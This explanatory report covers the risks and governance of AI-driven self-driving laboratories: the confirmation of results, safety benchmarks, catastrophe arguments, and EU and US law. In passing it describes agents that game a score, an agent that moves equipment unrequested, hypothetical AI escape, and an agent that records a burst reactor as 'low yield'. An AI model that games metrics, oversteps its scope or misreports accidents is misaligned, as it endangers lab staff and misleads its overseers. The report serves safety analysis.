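A check is more useful when it doesn't share the first method's errors. Suppose 40% of a campaign's promising results are false. A second measurement based on a different principle, which passes 90% of the true results and 10% of the false ones, lowers that share to about 7%. If the check shares the first method's error and passes 90% of the false results too, the share stays at 40%, even though every remaining result has passed two tests.

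The laboratory should also hold back at least one analysis from the optimiser, so that the search can't exploit errors in that analysis. A-Lab could have used its quick scans to choose recipes and reserved longer scans, read by different software, for the final products. The manual reanalysis partly met this standard. It didn't influence A-Lab's decisions, but it reused the patterns on which the claims were based.

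Finally, another laboratory should repeat the work with its own ingredients and equipment. Xu and colleagues, in their review of AI in physical laboratories, recommend agreeing beforehand on how far apart the two laboratories' results can be. Suppose the laboratories choose a margin of 5 percentage points for a reaction's yield. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference in yield runs from −4 to +2 points, it lies within the margin, and the second laboratory has reproduced the result. If the interval runs from −8 to +6, the test was too imprecise to show whether the result was reproduced.

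### Confirmation in 28 workflows

Xu and colleagues also recorded how 28 projects followed up their results. Their list includes A-Lab, the thin-film laboratory Ada and the battery robot Clio. Eight of the projects are instruments or vehicles that choose where to measure, such as a Mars rover, and two are software that only proposes experiments. The second column of numbers leaves out these ten, because many of them don't claim to have found a better material or molecule.

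| Reported confirmation | All 28 projects | 18 laboratories in chemistry, materials and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal measurement | 3 | 2 |
| Repeat or follow-up test | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| None reported | 11 | 2 |
| Unclear | 4 | 4 |

Twelve of the 18 laboratories reported some kind of confirmation, but only two reported an orthogonal measurement, meaning one based on a different physical principle. This suggests that laboratories usually repeat or extend the same kind of test, which leaves them exposed to the kind of error that misled A-Lab.

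These counts are a rough guide. Xu and colleagues didn't select the projects systematically, and they haven't tested whether other readers would classify them the same way. Some projects with no reported confirmation may have confirmed their results without publishing it. The categories are also broad. A-Lab counts as having a repeat or follow-up test, although its most important check was a new analysis of old patterns, and confirmation by another laboratory has no separate category.

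### The cost of checking

Careful checking could cancel out much of the time a robot saves. A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. If an expert needed two hours to analyse each pattern properly, all 353 patterns would take 88 working days. Leeman and colleagues warn that an automated laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis.

But the expert doesn't need to check every pattern before publication. Analysing only the 41 claimed successes would take about ten working days, less time than the campaign took. An unchecked mistake could still mislead the search, because A-Lab used its earlier identifications to decide which recipes to skip. A few random checks during the campaign would reduce this risk.

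Xu and colleagues offer a simple model for dividing a fixed number of experiments between searching and confirming. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments, one in ten searches produces a promising candidate, and each confirmation uses one experiment. Under the model, the laboratory reserves 13 experiments for confirmation, enough to test 8.6 candidates on average. If it reserved fewer, more candidates would go untested, while a larger reserve would leave too few searches to find them. In practice, an orthogonal measurement may take far more money or instrument time than one search, so the laboratory would have to budget in those units instead of counting experiments.

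There is a reasonable case for publishing quickly and checking later. Gerbrand Ceder's group, which built A-Lab, has argued that the system can rapidly show that a substance can be made, after which human chemists can improve the recipe and study the material. A list with some false entries can still be useful if chemists know that the entries are candidates. Leeman and colleagues reply that the data did not even show that the new materials could be made. In *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World that people tend to feel AI has to change everything "right now".

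Correcting the record took far longer than the experiments. The critics published their objections within a few months, but the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper. The summary of the corrected paper in the public archive PubMed Central still includes the claim that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

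## How serious the harm could be and who is responsible

Chemists lost time and trust over A-Lab's disputed materials, but no one was injured. The same faults, such as a poor measure of success or a check that comes too late, could do more damage in a laboratory with pressurised reactors or live organisms. The law is only partly clear about who would be responsible for that damage.

### Harms from small to large

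| Harm | What has happened | What only tests have shown | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted experiments | A unit error by GPT-5 ruined a plate of protein reactions | Agents that saw only a score raised it without real improvement in up to 39% of decisions | A long campaign spends its whole budget on the wrong aim |
| False findings that spread | A-Lab's claim of 41 novel compounds stood for more than two years | False papers corrupted a store of medical knowledge | Automated laboratories keep learning from one another's errors |
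| Damaged equipment and injury | An agent lowered a microscope's tip without a request to do so | Models overlook hazards in laboratory photographs | An AI-chosen reaction injures someone |
| Release of hazardous material | No known case | No published test in a real laboratory | An agent makes something dangerous, and it escapes |
| Research that people no longer direct | AutoDNA's agents chose their own search range, though people set the aim | Agents ran whole computational projects and wrote the papers | Software picks the questions, and people can't judge the answers |

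A wasted campaign loses at most its budget, but the harm from false findings has no such limit because other people and programs build on them. The model that suggested A-Lab's recipes had learned from published procedures, and a successor could learn from A-Lab's own mistaken reports. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models generated malicious medical papers that corrupted a network of medical facts. Unintentional errors could spread in the same way.

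Physical harm is more serious. King points out that a false statement from a language model is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard. Accidents in ordinary chemistry laboratories have killed people. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robot chemists, adds that few methods let a robot judge whether it is safe to continue a task. The robot's laser scanner can miss a vial, a contaminated glove or a small spill on the floor, and its lithium-ion battery can explode in a fire.

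No published report appears to describe an injury from an experiment that AI chose, but this is only weak evidence of safety. Even if a million such experiments had caused no injuries, the true injury rate could still be as high as three per million, using the usual 95% upper limit. Many of the experiments so far also used tiny volumes of fairly harmless liquids, such as food colouring, so their safety record is no guide to the risk of running a reactor at 20 bar.

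The largest harms are still conjecture. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes hypothetical AI systems whose discoveries people can neither understand nor verify, and which might act against human interests, even destroying the human race. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, has a milder worry. He argues in Newsday that scientists who merely verify the output of autonomous tools become an add-on to research, and may lose control over what counts as science. That loss of control could result from a series of reasonable decisions to let the software choose the next question as well as the next experiment, without any accident or hostile machine.

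### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that an automated laboratory could cause a catastrophe usually rests on four premises:

1. Language-model agents are capable of planning and running dangerous experiments.
2. Automated equipment lets them do so without human hands.
3. Their objective rewards a result and leaves out safety.
4. People can't review or stop the experiments in time.

The argument also requires that the laboratory has, or can obtain, something that could harm many people outside the building, and that containment fails. A capable agent running the colour mixer all night, with no safety term in its objective and nobody watching, could at worst stain the bench. Most self-driving laboratories do not have access to anything that could cause such widespread harm, so the argument applies mainly to the few that handle dangerous organisms or large amounts of hazardous chemicals.

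Among those few, the risk depends on whether the four conditions tend to occur together. Suppose each is present in 10% of high-hazard laboratories. If they are independent, all four coincide in one laboratory in 10,000. But suppose 5% of the laboratories are careless, and each condition is present in half of them and in few enough of the rest to keep the overall rate at 10%. All four then coincide in about one laboratory in 316, more than 30 times as often. An inspector who knew only the averages could not tell these situations apart, so it makes sense to look for laboratories that are weak in several ways at once.

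### Whether agents recognise danger

An agent can run an experiment competently and still fail to see that it is dangerous. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on lab safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks. The tasks were based on 404 realistic scenarios and required models to identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Zhou and colleagues warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead scientists to trust such models too much.

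Those models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 164 tasks, using photographs from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then described the hazards in their own words and planned what the robot should do. At the two highest of the four risk levels, the right response was to stop and alert someone, or to refuse. The table gives percentages.

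| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Dangerous tasks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9 | 48.6 | 34.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score of these four models, yet it underestimated the danger of nearly half of the dangerous tasks. A laboratory that chose its agent by a multiple-choice safety exam could therefore choose badly. But GPT-5.2 helped to write the tasks, which may have given it an advantage. No robot carried out the plans, so the scores also don't show how often a physical safeguard would have stopped a bad one.

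A more recent test suggests that models are getting closer to human scientists in general laboratory judgement. In *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 756 questions based on real laboratory records, such as what a photograph of a reaction showed and what to do next. On 100 of these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%, while five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five people with or studying for a PhD averaged 45.9%. Even the PhD group averaged below half, so the questions were evidently hard, and a low score doesn't mean that a model is useless.

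In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 22.7%, about half its original score, when Li and colleagues swapped the pictures for ones from other experiments. Some of its marks apparently came from advice that sounds right for many experiments, but the right response to an emergency depends on what is in the flask. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may do better.

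The premise about capability is partly true, and poor recognition of hazards makes it more worrying. An agent can cause an accident if it can operate the equipment and doesn't notice the danger, whereas a deliberate plot would require it to understand danger very well.

### Human hands and human judgement

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of LabOS and MedOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN in 2026 that an AI system is fairly unlikely to escape its constraints and cause physical harm, for instance with a virus it had designed. The system would still need a human accomplice to get the virus made and released, and manufacturing involves inspections, quality checks and tamper-resistant records. Cong added that researchers are making progress in connecting AI to laboratories, and that people may be trusting AI too much.

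His argument combines two claims, which automation affects differently. The first is that AI can't handle materials without people, which is already almost untrue inside some laboratories, such as AutoDNA. The second is that the people involved would notice something wrong and refuse to help, which depends on what they know. A technician who refills numbered bottles may have no idea what the robot will make. In GPT-5's protein campaign, technicians reportedly noticed overfilled wells and ran the plate anyway.

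The second claim is even weaker for laboratories that work for remote customers, because their staff see only the part of a project that the customer sends. Tang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. The inspections that Cong mentions apply to manufacturers, and many research laboratories have no equivalent.

Cong's view is most convincing about harm outside the laboratory. Someone has to supply the hazardous starting material, and an automated bench can't carry its product through a locked door. These limits are a good reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely at present. They are less reassuring about a fire or an injured technician, since either can happen without anything leaving the room.

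Cong also recommends giving agents a standing instruction: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The instruction is worth adding because a similar statement of scope reduced GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks, but a laboratory that relies on it alone is trusting the agent to enforce its own limits.

### Safety outside the objective

Most campaigns leave safety out of the objective, which is harmless if hard constraints enforce it separately. But many constraints only test whether a command is allowed, without checking that the chemistry is safe. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose which samples an instrument should measure, after people had prepared the plate and approved the limits. Its checks controlled which actions reached the instrument but did not test whether an experiment was hazardous. The paper suggests that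 a separate chemical-safety agent assess the hazards before people approve a campaign.

Chemical rules can also go into the software that checks each run. VERID, the system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), simulates each run beforehand and rejects it if it finds reagents that could react dangerously, overfilled containers or collisions. A list of dangerous combinations protects only against known reactions, and a campaign that searches for new ones will sooner or later try a combination that nobody has listed.

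A person can't review every experiment in a fast laboratory, but whether this matters depends on how quickly the hazard develops. If a culture takes two days to grow, a scientist who checks it daily has time to stop it. No reviewer is fast enough to stop a reaction that can overheat in four minutes, so a laboratory running one needs an automatic shut-off, or volumes so small that a burst tube would do little damage. The slowness of human review is therefore a reason to add physical safeguards at least as much as to add reviewers.

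### Proposed safeguards

Tang and colleagues argue that developers should put risk control ahead of autonomy. They propose training and licences for users, certification for developers, and audits of both. They would restrict agents to a fixed list of actions, have them simulate a plan's consequences, and ask a committee of experts to approve the use of critical tools. They would handle urgent decisions with responses that people had validated in advance, and give decisions with long-term effects a slower and fuller review.

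Until these measures are ready, they want close expert supervision, with autonomous work limited to well-understood, lower-risk experiments. An agent could take on more as it met safety targets. It is hard to decide what those targets should measure, because o3's multiple-choice score was a poor guide to how well it judged dangerous tasks.

A fixed list of actions is the most practical of these proposals, because a laboratory can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. Licences would need a regulator, and a licensed chemist can still forget to set a limit. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough checks slow the work. They also say they did not test attacks on existing systems and do not believe their analysis applies to robustly designed ones. Their paper is useful for identifying what could go wrong, but it does not estimate how likely any of it is.

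### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. These requirements are close to what a self-driving laboratory needs, but Article 14 will rarely apply to one.

One obstacle is the research exemption in the EU AI Act. Article 2(6), as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI that people built and put to use only for scientific research and development. The exemption is meant to respect freedom of science, according to *Recital 25* on AI Act Explorer. A Bayesian optimiser that a university wrote for its own reactor would probably be exempt. But under the same recital, the Act still covers any other AI system used for research, including general-purpose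 language models, which companies build for many uses.

An agent that connects such a model to laboratory instruments is harder to classify, because the agent was built for research but the model inside it was not. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption narrowly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub may become subject to the Act.

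Even if the Act covers an agent, Article 14 applies only when the agent counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not laboratory research. AI can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products. A laboratory robot might once have fallen under this rule as machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the amendment leaves AI in machinery to that sector's rules and removes the Act's technical obligations for it.

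The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind anyone in December 2026, and it will probably not cover a typical self-driving laboratory even after those dates.

### Rules in the United States

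The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. The order gave the department 240 days to review which federal facilities had robotic laboratories capable of AI-directed experiments, and what technical and operational standards they needed. It treats these laboratories mainly as a national capability to expand, and although it sets security requirements, it does not specify who is responsible if an AI-chosen experiment injures someone. At the department's own sites, older worker-safety rules make the contractor that runs the laboratory responsible.

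Biology has a more developed system of advance review. Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for work with engineered genetic material must have a biosafety committee, and the lead scientist is responsible for following the approved plan. This works well when a person writes the plan and follows it. If an agent can change the organism or the inserted gene between experiments, the committee has to approve a range of experiments, and someone has to keep the agent within it. The lead scientist would be responsible for a breach even if she learned of it only afterwards. A private company without such funding may have no committee.

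The US government's 2024 framework for suppliers of synthetic DNA asks them to screen both orders and customers, and a 2025 executive order called for its revision. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers who send instructions online, appear to have no equivalent federal duty, so each company largely decides whom to serve.

Identity checks alone would not solve the problem. If a respected university gave an agent access to its account, the account would pass every check even if nobody at the university had read the experiment the agent submitted. A cloud laboratory would also have to examine the experiment and ask for the name of a person who had approved it.

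### Answering for false results

Research-integrity rules apply to people. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, misconduct means fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and does not include honest error. A scientist who publishes a reading invented by an AI agent has therefore committed misconduct only if she knew it was invented or was reckless. Someone who never compared the agent's numbers with the instrument files might well be reckless, but investigators have little precedent for deciding how much checking is enough. Leading medical journals refuse to list AI as an author and hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper.

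Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, argue that this can still leave a responsibility gap. A machine can't be held to account, and a person who couldn't check its work, because they lacked the training or the results were too complicated, is not fully responsible either. They suggest that a research team appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the AI-assisted part of the team's work.

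### A burst reactor at three in the morning

A hypothetical accident shows where these rules leave gaps. A university chemistry group runs a series of experiments overnight to maximise yield. An agent based on a commercial language model chooses the recipes, and a start-up supplied the control software. The staff have limited temperature and pressure, but not how much of one ingredient the agent may add at once. The agent adds a large amount of it, the mixture overheats, and the glass vessel bursts before the heater switches off. Flying glass cuts a doctoral student who has come in to deal with an alarm. The agent records the experiment as "low yield", and the group later publishes the results without mentioning the accident.

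| Rule | Who would answer |
|---|---|
| AI Act, research exemption applies | Nobody |
| AI Act, exemption does not apply | Probably nobody for the lack of oversight, because the agent is not high-risk |
| Genesis Mission order | Nobody |
| Biosafety review | Nobody, because the experiment involves no biological material |
| Cloud-laboratory screening | Nobody, because the group used its own laboratory |
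| Research-integrity rules | The scientists who published, if they recklessly reported a false result |
| Workplace-safety law | The university, as the student's employer |
| Product-liability law | The start-up, if its software was defective |

Ordinary workplace safety law largely determines who is responsible. In the United States, the federal standard for laboratories, on which Sun and colleagues based their test, requires employers to have a written plan for protecting staff from hazardous chemicals. The university has this duty even if software chose the recipe. But the standard protects employees, so it may not cover an unpaid student. It also may not cover staff at a public university in a state that has no safety programme of its own for public workers.

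Product liability is less certain. The European Union's revised directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026, so an injured student there would have to prove that the software was defective, but not that the start-up was careless. The start-up would reply that the software had enforced every limit the staff entered. A court would have to decide whether software for running chemistry unattended is defective if it doesn't ask for a limit on each ingredient.

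None of these rules would have required anyone to look at that recipe before the robot mixed it, or to be able to stop it. An AI guarantor could fill this gap if the group chose her before the campaign, had her approve the limits, and gave her the authority to slow the campaign down. If she signed for 100 experiments a day without time to read them, she would take the blame for decisions she never controlled.
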